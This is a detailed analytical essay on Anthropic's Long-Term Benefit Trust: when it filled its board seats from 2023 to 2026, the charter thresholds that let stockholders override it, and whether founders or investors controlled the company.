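Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, but admitted not knowing how much that would burden the company. With a threshold of 50%, Anthropic could sell a block with 49% of the votes without triggering this rule. A threshold of 2% would have covered far smaller deals, including many ordinary funding rounds, and delaying each by five days might have been a nuisance. A threshold of perhaps 10% or 20% would have alerted the trustees to a new stockholder with substantial influence while exempting most small investments.

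Five days is enough time to call an emergency board meeting, but not much time to examine a complicated sale. The trustees' best response would have been to ask the directors they had elected to vote against it. In July 2024 the trust was entitled to two directors, who would have needed a third vote to defeat a sale. From November it was entitled to three. If the trust had filled all three seats, those directors could have defeated a sale on their own.

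## When the trust filled its seats, 2023 to 2026

The trust had elected only one director when it became entitled to three of Anthropic's five board seats in November 2024. The trustees elected a second in May 2025 and the rest in 2026. Until the trustees use their right to elect a director, the seat stays empty or the current director keeps it.

Anthropic's 2023 promise of a board majority within four years could mean that the trust would have the right to elect a majority by then, or that it would have elected one. Directors chosen by the trust first formed a majority in April 2026, and that majority lasted about five weeks.

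| Period | Seats the trust was entitled to fill | Seats held by directors it had elected | Size of the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023 to late May 2024 | 1 | 0 | 5 seats, 4 filled |
| Late May to July 2024 | 1 | 1 | 5 seats, 4 filled |
| July to November 2024 | 2 | 1 | 5 seats, 4 filled |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | 3 | 1 | 5 seats, 4 filled |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 3 | 2 | 5 seats, all filled |
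| 13 February to 14 April 2026 | 4 | 3 (inferred) | 7 seats, 6 filled |
| 14 April to 22 May 2026 | 4 | 4 | 7 seats, all filled |
| From 22 May 2026 | 4 | 3 | 7 seats, 6 filled |

The inferred figure depends on who elected Chris Liddell, which Anthropic did not announce.

### Muehlhauser leaves and Kreps arrives

Before the trust elected anyone, the board had four members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Razavi held the preferred holders' seat, and the other three probably held the common holders' seats. Vox had reported that the trust would elect a fifth director in autumn 2023, but the autumn passed without an announcement.

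On 29 May 2024, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent, to the board. Muehlhauser left the board at about the same time. If he held a common seat, the trust could not have removed him.

Because Kreps joined the board as Muehlhauser left, outsiders could not easily tell how Kreps had got there. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, written that summer, Stein-Perlman listed the election of Kreps among the open questions. It was unclear whether the trust had really chosen Kreps, and whether Kreps had taken the fifth seat or replaced Muehlhauser.

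There is now good evidence that the trust chose Kreps. Kingston, a business ethics professor, pointed out that Anthropic's announcement credited the trust with the appointment. In a January 2026 statement published by Anthropic (2026), Shah, the trust's chair, thanked two departing trustees for their work in "appointing board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings". It is not clear from these statements who first proposed Kreps. The trustees might have found him themselves or accepted a name from Anthropic's executives.

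Kreps most likely took the fifth seat. The trust was entitled to only one director in May 2024, and Vox described that director as an addition to the existing four. At least one observer complained in 2024 that the trust had still not filled Muehlhauser's seat, which would make no sense if Kreps had taken it. On this reading, the trust's first seat was empty for six to nine months.

### Hastings and the third seat

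Muehlhauser's old seat probably became the trust's second in July 2024, and it stayed empty for another ten months. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The trust's role in his appointment is as well documented as its role in Kreps's. According to Kingston, Anthropic credited the trust in the first paragraph of its announcement, and Shah later confirmed the trust's role.

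All five seats were now filled, but the trust had elected only two of the three directors it was entitled to. Razavi held the preferred holders' seat. The common holders had been entitled to only one seat since November 2024, but both Amodeis were still on the board, so one of them must have held a seat that the trust had the right to fill.

This was legal because, under Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law, directors stay in office until stockholders elect their successors, unless they resign or the stockholders remove them first. Both founders could remain on the board as long as the trustees did nothing.

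The trustees had put Kreps and Hastings into empty seats, but a third director would have displaced either Anthropic's chief executive or its president unless the board grew. This could explain why the trust elected nobody in the nine months after Hastings joined. The explanation is an inference from how the charter divides the seats and who the directors were, and neither Anthropic nor the trustees have given it as their reason.

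### From five seats to seven

On 13 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Chris Liddell had joined the two Amodeis, Razavi, Kreps and Hastings on the board. Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. His appointment brought the board to six directors, so Anthropic must have expanded it beyond five seats by then. This is consistent with Zinner, who dates the trust's right to a fourth seat to February.

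The occasion was probably Anthropic's Series G funding round, which raised $30 billion at about the same time. A company usually has to amend its charter before a round to create the preferred stock it will sell, and it can change the number of directors in the same amendment.

The trust got one of the two new seats, and the common holders got the other. With only three of the seven seats, the trust would have lost its right to elect a majority. The common holders' extra seat let both Amodeis sit on their behalf, so the trust could elect two more directors without asking either founder to leave.

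Anthropic did not disclose who had elected Liddell. Its announcement contained only the standard statement that stockholders and the trust elect the board. loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen him. If the Amodeis held the two common seats and Razavi the preferred seat, only a trust seat was left for Liddell.

Two months later, on 14 April, Anthropic said explicitly that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It added that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". A majority of the seven-member board is at least four directors, and Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan account for three, so the trust must also have elected at least one of the others.

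Kingston first thought the fourth was Liddell. After a suggestion from Stein-Perlman, Kingston decided it was more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. In that case the common holders would have elected Liddell, which would explain why Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced him. If the trustees had formally elected Daniela Amodei to their third seat, that would also explain how both Amodeis stayed on the old five-member board.

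The trust still seems more likely to have elected Liddell than Daniela Amodei. The common holders gained a second seat in the month Liddell joined, and she was the obvious person to take it, as the second founder on the board. If the trust had already elected her when Hastings arrived in May 2025, its directors would have made up three of the five. Anthropic would have had good reason to announce this, since critics were asking why the trust had no majority, but it announced a majority only eleven months later and presented it as new.

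The board had four trust-elected directors in April 2026 on either reading. The difference is that the trustees could have removed Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, from the board if she held a trust seat, but not if she held a common seat.

### Seventeen months without a majority

From the day in November 2024 when the trust became entitled to a majority, it took between 500 and 529 days for its directors to form one, depending on the exact day. That is about seventeen months. (If the trust had elected Daniela Amodei by May 2025, the gap was only about six months.)

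Anthropic's announcements describe the new directors' careers but give no reason for the timing. In 2023 Anthropic said the trust's rights would grow gradually because it wanted to be able to correct an experimental structure and thought that young companies often work best with few parties involved in their governance. This explains when the trust gained its rights, but not why the trustees then left some of them unused.

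The only other explanations come from online discussions among people who follow Anthropic's governance. In 2025 one defender of the trust, who had long experience with nonprofit boards, argued that the trustees had no deadline for electing anyone and that a few months was a reasonable time to find the right person. Another commenter, a former management consultant, said a board may already have chosen someone who cannot start yet. For example, the candidate might first have to sell shares in a competitor or wait out restrictions after leaving a government job.

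Both descriptions of how boards recruit are plausible, but neither commenter offered evidence about a particular candidate for Anthropic's board. The trust's critics accepted that it had no deadline, but replied that the delays had been much longer than a few months.

Public descriptions of the trust made the gap harder to notice. Kingston found it strange that Anthropic still linked to a description of the trust's majority as a future event. As late as October 2026, Kahn wrote that the trust had the right to elect a growing share of the board "and eventually a majority". Readers could easily have concluded that the trust did not yet have the right to elect a majority, although it had held that right for almost two years.

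### The trustees who made the choices

The trust was often short of trustees as well as directors. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and nobody replaced either for more than a year. That left Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson as the only voting trustees when the trust appointed Kreps and, a year later, Hastings.

Richard Fontaine, whose national security experience Anthropic emphasised, became the fourth trustee in June 2025. In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, but Bahl and Robinson left, which brought the number back to three. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar were the trustees when Narasimhan and Liddell each joined the board.

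Each time Anthropic announced a director chosen by the trust, the trust had only three of its five voting trustees. Anthropic announced none in the autumn of 2023, when the trust had all five, or in the second half of 2025, when it had four. A shortage of trustees is therefore a weak explanation for the empty board seats. It may still have slowed the search for directors, because the same few people also had to look for new trustees while running other organisations.

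The trustees' expertise also affects which candidates for director they can find and how well they can judge them. Christiano was a leading researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kingston quotes Stein-Perlman, who called it "maybe quite concerning" if the trust's two AI safety experts had left without similar replacements while the trust was choosing directors from outside the field. Kingston thought the 2026 trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of losing control of AI systems less well.

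The directors' backgrounds give this worry some support. Kreps and Hastings came from technology companies, Narasimhan from medicine, and Liddell from corporate finance and government. Muehlhauser, who had worked on AI risk for years, left as the first of these four arrived. Narasimhan's career is still relevant to safety, since drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before they sell it. Anthropic emphasised this experience when it announced his appointment.

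The trust was short of trustees again after Kreps left the board. Bernanke joined in July 2026, but Cuéllar left in August, leaving only three trustees. Investors had not voted to shrink the trust, a possibility Kingston raised. Stubbs filled one of the two vacancies in October, and Zinner confirms from the company's prospectus that the trust still had five positions.

### The empty seat in 2026

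Kingston records that Kreps announced his resignation on LinkedIn on 22 May 2026. The trust's directors had been a majority for 38 days. A chart of Anthropic's leadership by the journalist Palazzolo, last updated on 18 May, still shows all seven directors. Its list of directors matches the one Anthropic gave in April, but the chart is unreliable on dates, since it also lists Matheny and Bahl as trustees.

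loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest. That is a common reason for an executive to leave another technology company's board, but it is only a guess in this case. There is also no indication that the trust asked Kreps to go.

His departure left six directors. The trust had elected Hastings, Narasimhan and, on the more likely account, Liddell. The other stockholders had elected the two Amodeis and Razavi. The board was unchanged in early October, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

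If the six directors had voted that month on releasing a new model, with the trust's three directors against it and the other three in favour, Dario Amodei could have used the chief executive's additional vote to pass the motion four to three.

If the trust's directors had proposed a delay and the others had opposed it, they would have lost by the same margin because of the additional vote. With a fourth director who agreed with them, they would have won both votes by four to three. The empty seat therefore gave the other three directors control of a divided board.

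The two sides might not have voted as blocs, however. Razavi represented investors, whose interests could differ from the founders', and her vote would have given the trust's three directors a four-to-two majority. Any of those three could also have sided with the founders.

The trustees could have ended this disadvantage at any time by filling the seat. In 2025, one commenter suggested that a body in this position could keep a list of people to appoint in an emergency. If the trustees had such a list, a vacancy was less dangerous than it looked. But they would have needed to learn of a dispute before the board voted, and a director appointed during the dispute would have known little about the company.

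During the vacancy, the board also oversaw preparations for Anthropic's public offering without a majority of trust-elected directors. According to Kahn, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026, the month after Kreps left. There is no sign that the directors disagreed about the preparations, or that a seventh director would have changed the result.

The three remaining trust-elected directors had prominent roles. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from 27 October, names Hastings as the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. It mentions no successor to Kreps, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026, more than six months after he resigned.

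## How the rules for overriding the trust tightened

The trustees could fill an empty seat at any time, but a large enough majority of Anthropic's other stockholders could change the trust's powers, including that right, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in 2023 and said that the required majorities would increase as the trust's power phased in. Under the charter's schedule, however, they stayed the same throughout the phase-in and rose only once, in November 2025, a year after the trust became entitled to elect most of the board.

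### Three ways to change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a change that could materially alter the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders both consent.
- The trustees and the directors both consent, without a stockholder vote. This was possible only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the directors.
- A supermajority of the stockholders approves the change, whether or not the trustees agree.

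Letting the trustees and directors make changes together was a quick way to fix mistakes in an untested design. It was also reasonably safe at first, because founders and investors elected most of the directors, so two sides with different interests had to agree.

Once the trust could elect a majority of the board, the board's approval was no longer a safeguard. The trustees could have chosen directors who would approve whatever they proposed, such as longer terms for themselves or a rule that only a unanimous stockholder vote could override them. From then on, the trustees needed the stockholders' consent instead.

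The change depended on how many directors the trustees were entitled to elect, so it took effect in November 2024 even though they had elected only one of the four serving directors. The other three could still have acted as a check on the trustees, but the trustees could no longer avoid a stockholder vote by getting those directors' agreement.

The lawyers gave two reasons for making the stockholder override harder to use over time. Anthropic would have more experience of how the trust worked, and it would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. The greater danger in the early years was that nobody could correct a badly designed trust, but later it was that stockholders might abolish a trust that worked as intended because it had become inconvenient.

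### The thresholds before and after November 2025

Anthropic's public statements gave no percentages, but Stein-Perlman found them in the charter and quoted them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could reach the required majority, the charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold", in either of two ways. In a group vote, the founders, the Series A investors and the other voting preferred holders each had to approve the change separately. In a pooled vote, all the voting stock counted together.

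| Vote | Whose stock counted | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group vote (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Pooled vote | All voting stock except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

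The requirement for Series A stock became slightly easier to meet. The wording changed from "a majority" to "at least fifty percent", so exactly half would have been enough from November 2025. This may have been a drafting accident.

The thresholds rose a year after the Final Phase-In Date, so fast fundraising brought this stronger protection forward too. If Anthropic had raised money slowly, the lower thresholds could have lasted until 24 May 2028. The reader who ordered the March 2025 version of the charter found the same higher thresholds in it, so Anthropic had not lowered them by then.

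Much of Anthropic's stock did not count, including the non-voting shares of Amazon and Google. Israel, the general counsel, told TIME that the Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, carried no votes either. The pooled vote also excluded the trust's Class T stock, so the trustees could not vote against their own removal. Ordinary employees' voting common stock counted in the pooled vote but not in the group vote.

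Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic's description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these figures. This complaint about the wording is fair, because a reader of Anthropic's statement would expect the threshold to rise with each new seat, but it stayed the same as the trust went from one seat to three. Anthropic may instead have been describing steps in the Trust Agreement, which was still private, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged.

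### Who could block an override

To stop an override, opponents had to defeat both kinds of vote. Suppose, for example, that the voting stock, excluding Class T, carries 1,000 votes. The founders have 300, other employees 200, the Series A investors 100 and the other voting preferred holders 400.

Before November 2025, a group vote would have needed 151 of the founders' votes, 51 from Series A and 201 from the other preferred holders. These add up to 403, well under half of all votes. An ordinary charter amendment under Delaware law also needs a majority of all votes, which would have raised the number to 501. From November 2025, the group vote would have needed 225, 50 and 300 votes from the same three groups, or 575 in total. The number needed in the pooled vote would have risen from 750 to 850.

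| Who opposes the override | Votes left in favour | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the founders | 700 | Fails | Fails |
| All the other voting preferred holders | 600 | Fails | Fails |
| All the employees | 800 | Passes either way | Passes by group vote |
| All the Series A investors | 900 | Passes by pooled vote | Passes by pooled vote |
| The Series A investors and one founder with 80 votes | 820 | Passes by pooled vote | Fails |

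The last row shows how the higher thresholds made a pooled vote easier to defeat. The Series A investors could always defeat a group vote, but before November 2025 they needed allies with more than 150 further votes to defeat a pooled one. Afterwards they needed only a little over 50. In general, defeating a pooled vote took more than 25% of the votes before the change and more than 15% after it.

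Under both sets of rules, the founders could protect the trust from the investors but could not override it by themselves. Investors could not win a group vote without the founders, and in this example they could not win a pooled vote without them either. The trustees were in far more danger if the founders and most investors both opposed the trust.

New share sales could change this. If the company in the example sold new preferred stock carrying another 1,000 votes, the founders would have exactly 15% of the votes and everyone else 85%. A pooled vote could then succeed without any founder's support, even under the higher threshold. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic's ability to create or transfer voting power might be important for this reason.

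Outsiders also could not tell exactly who counted as a founder for this purpose, because the definition of "Founders" was in the private Voting Agreement. For example, they could not tell whether the shares of a founder who left would still count in that group.

### Three-quarters of the board

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required board approval as well as stockholder votes to amend the parts of the charter that protected the trust. At least 75% of the board had to approve any change to the rules on Class T stock or to the article on amendments. On a five-member board, that meant four directors, so any two could block a change.

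Under this rule, two of the five directors could block such an amendment, although Stein-Perlman expected the rule to give the trust a great deal of independence once it had elected three. The trust became entitled to a second director in July 2024, four months before it was entitled to a majority. If it had filled both seats then, its directors could already have blocked such an amendment.

The trust could not be sure of blocking an amendment until Reed Hastings joined Jay Kreps on the board in May 2025. For the year before that, Kreps was one of four serving directors. If the rule counted only serving directors, the other three made up exactly 75% and could have approved an amendment over his objection. If it also counted the empty seat, an amendment needed four votes, so Kreps alone could have blocked it.

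This protection did not weaken as the board grew. On a board of seven, 75% is 5.25, so six directors must agree, and two can still block.

The same rule also limited the trust, which needed a fourth director's vote to strengthen its own rights in these parts of the charter, even when it could elect three of the five directors. The preferred director and the common holders' director could together have blocked such a change.

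Trust-elected directors could therefore block a hostile charter amendment even if 85% of the voting stock supported it. This fits badly with Anthropic's description of a failsafe that works without the trustees' consent. The trustees would have had no formal vote, but directors they could elect and remove would have had one. Either the override stopped working once the trust had two directors, which would make it much weaker than Anthropic implied, or stockholders could use it without amending the charter.

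### Stein-Perlman's argument that the trust might be powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, by Stein-Perlman, started from Anthropic's own description of the override, which let stockholders change or abolish the trust without the trustees' consent. The number of votes this took was not yet widely known, and outsiders did not know who held them, so a small number of investors might have been able to do it easily.

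The power could constrain the trustees even if stockholders never used it. Trustees might avoid a controversial decision if they believed it would lead stockholders to override them. The trust could then elect directors for years without ever acting against the stockholders' interests.

Stein-Perlman also counted Anthropic's secrecy against it, arguing that publishing a few percentages would have done the company very little harm. The only good reason Stein-Perlman could think of for withholding them was that the terms were weak and would make Anthropic look bad.

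Stein-Perlman argued that the public information was consistent with the trust being "quite subordinate to stockholders", but did not claim to have shown that it was. Stein-Perlman also accepted that somebody might need power over the trust, for example if it collapsed or acted illegitimately, and asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least to let an outside auditor read it and report on it.

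The argument from secrecy was the weakest part of the case. Anthropic had not publicised the percentages, but they were in a document filed with the state of Delaware, and anyone could order a copy. The reader who bought the March 2025 version paid $60. A trust that existed only for show would also not have needed percentages this strict.

The argument about threats is stronger, but a threat works only if stockholders could plausibly carry it out. Under the charter, investors who disliked a decision had to win over the founders or collect at least 75% of all the votes without them. The trustees therefore had less reason to fear angry investors than the post suggested, and more reason to worry about the founders, whose support could make an override possible.

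Commenters also argued about what the investments by Amazon and Google implied. One thought it unlikely that either company would put billions of dollars into a business that might pause its work for months or years, and inferred that investors must have more power than the trust. Another replied that people invest when they think the chance of losing everything is small enough. The reply is more convincing, because Amazon and Google invested without votes they could use in an override. Their decision suggests that they did not expect the trust to destroy the value of their shares, but it does not show that they could have stopped the trust from doing so.

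Some of the trustees would probably have refused to join if they had thought the trust was a sham, since they had professional reputations to protect and presumably had access to the agreement. Their joining is some evidence that they found the terms acceptable, though people can also join an imperfect body in the hope of doing some good.

After reading the charter, Stein-Perlman wrote in the second post that the lack of obvious problems was "a small positive update" and that the threshold was "pretty low until November 2025". Judging the threshold after that date required knowing who held the stock. Stein-Perlman later could not work this out from public information, but learned enough to conclude tentatively that the thresholds were reasonable.

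Most of the remaining worry was about the Trust Agreement. Stein-Perlman expected it to give Anthropic and its stockholders most of their power over the trust, and asked the company to commit to announcing major changes promptly. Without such a commitment, stockholders might have altered the trust without telling anyone.

### Enforcement by long-standing stockholders

Stein-Perlman also worried that the company and its long-standing stockholders had the right to enforce the Trust Agreement. Morley and colleagues did not say how large a stake the stockholders needed or how long they must have held it. To Stein-Perlman, this enforcement right sounded like an easy way for stockholders to undermine the trust without a supermajority.

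A person who enforces a trust can ask a court to make the trustees follow its existing terms, but cannot rewrite those terms or dismiss trustees merely for making an unwelcome decision. An independent person told Stein-Perlman that enforcement provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. Stein-Perlman welcomed this but had not verified it.

The minimum holding period probably protected the trust. Without it, an activist investor who thought Anthropic was losing money by being too careful could buy a large block of shares and immediately sue the trustees. One commenter suggested that the rule was meant to prevent this. The rule would have favoured founders and early investors, who had held their shares the longest.

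The lawyers referred to a percentage of the company's equity, but the override counted votes. Amazon and Google both owned large stakes, and Google had invested by 2023. If the Trust Agreement used the lawyers' wording, the two companies might have qualified to enforce the trust even though they could not vote to change it.

How much an enforcer could achieve depended on the trust's purpose, which covers profit as well as the public mission. A commenter asked whether this gave the trustees a duty to make sure the company earned a profit. If it did, an investor could sue trustees whose directors had delayed a valuable model, arguing that they had ignored half of their task. The trustees could answer that they had weighed both aims and put safety first. A court would probably be reluctant to overrule an honest judgment, but the possibility of a lawsuit might still make trustees more careful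 about offending large investors.

### Charter or Trust Agreement

Readers of different versions of the charter disagreed about the source of stockholders' power to override the trust. Stein-Perlman and the reader of the March 2025 version treated the Transfer Approval Threshold as the test for an override. After reading the September 2026 version, loops found nothing in it that would let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that the power must come from the Trust Agreement.

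The two readings are closer than they seem. The charter required meeting the threshold to amend certain articles, but such an amendment also needed the approval of 75% of the board and may have needed the trust's agreement.

Two other clauses suggest that it did. The charter allowed the Class T stock to convert into ordinary common stock, which would end the trust's special rights. In 2024 Stein-Perlman read this clause as leaving the decision to the trust. In 2026 loops found that conversion needed both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. The clause in Article IV that had puzzled Stein-Perlman seemed to prevent Anthropic from disempowering the trust while the Class T stock existed, which conflicted with the article that set a threshold for amendments.

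The requirements don't conflict if they all applied together, so that anyone who wanted to remove the trust's rights by amending the charter needed the approval of the stockholders, three-quarters of the board and the trust itself. Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law supports this reading. It requires a majority vote of a class of stock for any amendment that adversely changes that class's special rights, and the trust owned all the Class T stock. The board must also propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, so a board controlled by the trust could have declined to propose one.

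If a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust Agreement, they could get around all these obstacles by replacing the trustees or instructing them to convert the Class T stock. The trust would then have given the consent the charter required, and stockholders would not have needed a charter amendment or the votes of the trust's directors.

The main evidence against this explanation comes from Morley and colleagues, who drafted the documents. They wrote that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for amendments, including approval by a supermajority of stockholders alone. This could mean that the charter contained its own complete override in 2023, perhaps as an exception that later readers missed. It could equally mean that every document used the same percentages, and that the Trust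 Agreement required the trustees to cooperate once stockholders reached those percentages.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. The charter probably set the number of votes, while the Trust Agreement let stockholders act without the trustees. If so, the 75% board rule protected the trust against changes to the charter but not against a large enough majority of stockholders. The trust's real protection from November 2025 would then have been the size of the majority required, which was 85% in a pooled vote, or 75%, 50% and 75% in a group vote.

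This is still an inference from the charter and the lawyers' summary. The Trust Agreement that Anthropic published in October 2026 may not settle the question, because documents prepared for a public offering can contain new rules instead of the old ones. The rules did change. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust in the public company.

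## Reasons for the delay and the charge that investors were in control

Anthropic gave two reasons in 2023 for making the trust wait for its majority, even though stockholders could already overrule a trust that went wrong. It wanted room to correct an untested structure, and it supposed that a young company often works best when few parties share control, while an older one affects more outsiders and needs more checks. Critics worried that founders and investors would use the delay to settle the company's course before anyone independent had the votes to change it.

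### Room to correct mistakes

Electing one director first limits the harm from a bad appointment, because that director has only one vote in five. Anthropic and the trustees could then have changed how they looked for candidates before electing another. The stockholder override is too drastic a response to one bad appointment. There was also little precedent for the trust. Noah Feldman, who advised on the early design, told TIME that he knew of nothing exactly like it and that even the best designs sometimes fail.

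However, the trustees had elected only Jay Kreps by the time they became entitled to elect a majority of the board in November 2024. Anthropic therefore gained almost no experience of the stages it had planned as a trial, and the only evidence of how well the trust chose directors was Kreps's first six months on the board.

One charter change from those years, the 61% rule for certain board votes, affected a future trust majority. If the change was a correction based on experience, it favoured the investors.

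The precaution protected Anthropic from trustees with too much power, but it could not show whether they had too little, because they did not yet have the votes to try to restrain the company.

### Few parties at the start

Anthropic's second reason does not fit its 2023 board well. The company had just added a seat for its later investors. The Series A investors also had a director, Luke Muehlhauser, although the later division of seats might suggest that he represented the common holders. Four groups therefore had directors to elect in the first year: the common holders, the Series A investors, the later investors and the trust.

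That year, therefore, the common holders elected two of the five directors, not three, and no group elected a majority. The trust's second seat most likely came from the Series A investors in July 2024, and its third came from the common holders that November. After that, only three groups elected directors, so the board answered to fewer groups when the trust gained its majority than when the company was young.

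"Streamlined" governance can also mean fast decisions. Founders who run the company and sit on its board can change plans within days, and a start-up short of money may depend on this. That is a good reason for most start-ups to have streamlined governance, because a bad decision mainly hurts people who chose to invest or work there. But Anthropic had created the trust because it thought bad decisions at an AI company would not mainly hurt investors and staff. A small team with a very capable model can do more damage than a large company selling a weak one, so an AI company's age is a poor guide to how much oversight it needs.

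### Whether the company outgrew the schedule

Nobody can measure Anthropic's effects on the world directly. Its valuation is a crude substitute, since it reflects how widely investors expect people to use the company's models, but it shows the pace of growth. Notice.co put the valuation at $4 billion in May 2023. It reached $61.5 billion in early 2025, and the commentator Dubach gives $183 billion for September 2025 and $380 billion for February 2026. Revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion annualised.

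If the schedule had depended only on the fixed date, the trust would have had to wait until 24 May 2027. A year before that date, Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion, about 240 times its level when the schedule began, so a schedule based only on dates would have lagged far behind the company's growth.

The funding trigger largely solved this problem by giving the trust the right to elect a board majority in November 2024, a few months before the $61.5 billion valuation. The company's value had by then grown about fifteenfold, and it grew almost sixteenfold more by May 2026. In dollars, nearly all the growth came after the trust gained this right.

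Anthropic's own view of its models' dangers supports the same conclusion. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the tests and safeguards that models need as they become more dangerous. Anthropic first applied the policy's stricter third-level safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, six months after the trust became entitled to a board majority.

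The trust's legal rights kept up with Anthropic's growth better than its appointments did. The trustees could have elected a majority of the board much earlier than April 2026, when the trust's appointees first formed one. By then, Anthropic was worth almost a hundred times its 2023 value.

The eight-month lag in the funding trigger is harder to defend on these grounds, because the trustees could have looked for candidates before Anthropic raised the money.

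### The case that the trust arrived too late

Daniel Colson told TIME that Anthropic's need for money would limit its directors' choices. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the company "brags about its LTBT without having justified that it's great". Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

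These points make a stronger case together than separately. A majority of directors can quickly replace a chief executive, but would find it harder to replace the company's main supplier of computing power, its largest investors or the staff it hired to carry out a particular strategy. By the time the trust could elect a majority, the founders had already made most of these choices and had helped to select the people who would oversee the results. A later board could still change course, but with much more difficulty than an earlier one.

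The strategy was also part of the trust's rationale. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. A trustee who thought the company should stay small, or stop competing to build the most capable models, would have disagreed with this belief from the start.

Four decisions show what the trustees could do at different times. None shows that the trustees disagreed with the company or would have chosen differently.

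In September 2023, Anthropic introduced the trust to the public, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and announced that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion. Google made its own large commitment that autumn, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*. The trust's five trustees had not chosen any of the board's directors, but they could request information, offer advice and object to actions on which the charter required notice.

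In March 2024, Anthropic received Amazon's remaining $2.75 billion and released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best systems then available. The trustees were entitled to elect one director but had not yet done so. Even if they had, that director might not have had a vote on the release. In 2026, Stokel-Walker still found it unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who had the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit rule that the board should decide.

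In October 2024, Anthropic revised its safety policy. The new version left out the first policy's commitments to plan the company's finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to define the tests for the next danger level before training models at the current one. The trustees could elect two directors by then, but Kreps was the only one they had on the board. If they had filled both seats and opposed the change, their directors would have needed one more vote to defeat it. The trustees gained the right to elect a third director a month later.

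In September 2025, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The company had not previously taken money from a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund. Kreps and Reed Hastings held two of the five board seats. The trustees had been entitled to fill a third for ten months, but one of the two Amodeis still held it. If the trustees had wanted to stop the investment, they could have elected someone else to that seat before the vote.

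The argument that the trust's power came too late is therefore strongest for 2023 and the first ten months of 2024, when the schedule kept the trustees from electing a majority. It is much weaker for the Qatari investment, because the trustees could already legally elect most of the board by then. They may have approved of the investment, thought it outside their role or been unwilling to displace a founder over it. Anthropic had said from the beginning that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, though taking money from a foreign government is not obviously an ordinary commercial matter.

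### Whether investors were in control

People who say that investors controlled Anthropic during these years may mean one of three things, and the evidence for each is different. They may mean that investors elected most of the directors, that investors and founders together elected most of them, or that stockholders could abolish the trust if they disliked what it did.

Investors never elected most of the directors. They came closest before the end of May 2024, when two of the board's four members, Muehlhauser and Yasmin Razavi, represented investors. The other two were Dario and Daniela Amodei, so the investors' directors could not pass anything without a founder's vote. If the charter already gave the chief executive a tie-breaking vote, Dario Amodei could also have decided a two-to-two split in the founders' favour.

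Muehlhauser was also an unusual director for investors to elect. He worked in AI governance, and several of Anthropic's earliest backers were philanthropists worried about AI risk. He and Razavi, a venture capitalist, did not necessarily want the same things. After the Series A investors lost their seat in July 2024, investors elected only one director.

Founders and investors together did elect most of the directors. For about eighteen months after the Series C round in May 2023, this was a result of the phase-in schedule. Because the trustees had not used all their rights, it continued for about another seventeen months, until the trust's directors formed a majority.

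Counting the investors and founders as one group can exaggerate their unity. Investors wanted a return on their money, while the founders had proposed the trust and written the company's mission. The founders' directors could have voted with the trust's directors against the investors, and there is no public record of how any of them voted in a dispute.

Stockholders could also undo the trust, which is the danger Stein-Perlman raised in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. But investors generally needed the founders' support to do it, and there is no sign that anybody tried.

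It is therefore more accurate to say that the founders controlled Anthropic than that the investors did. The founders ran the company, held two board seats throughout and could block most attempts to override the trust. This changes the criticism but doesn't fully answer it, because founders can also have a great deal of money at stake, and they may find it harder than an outsider to see that a strategy they devised has become dangerous.

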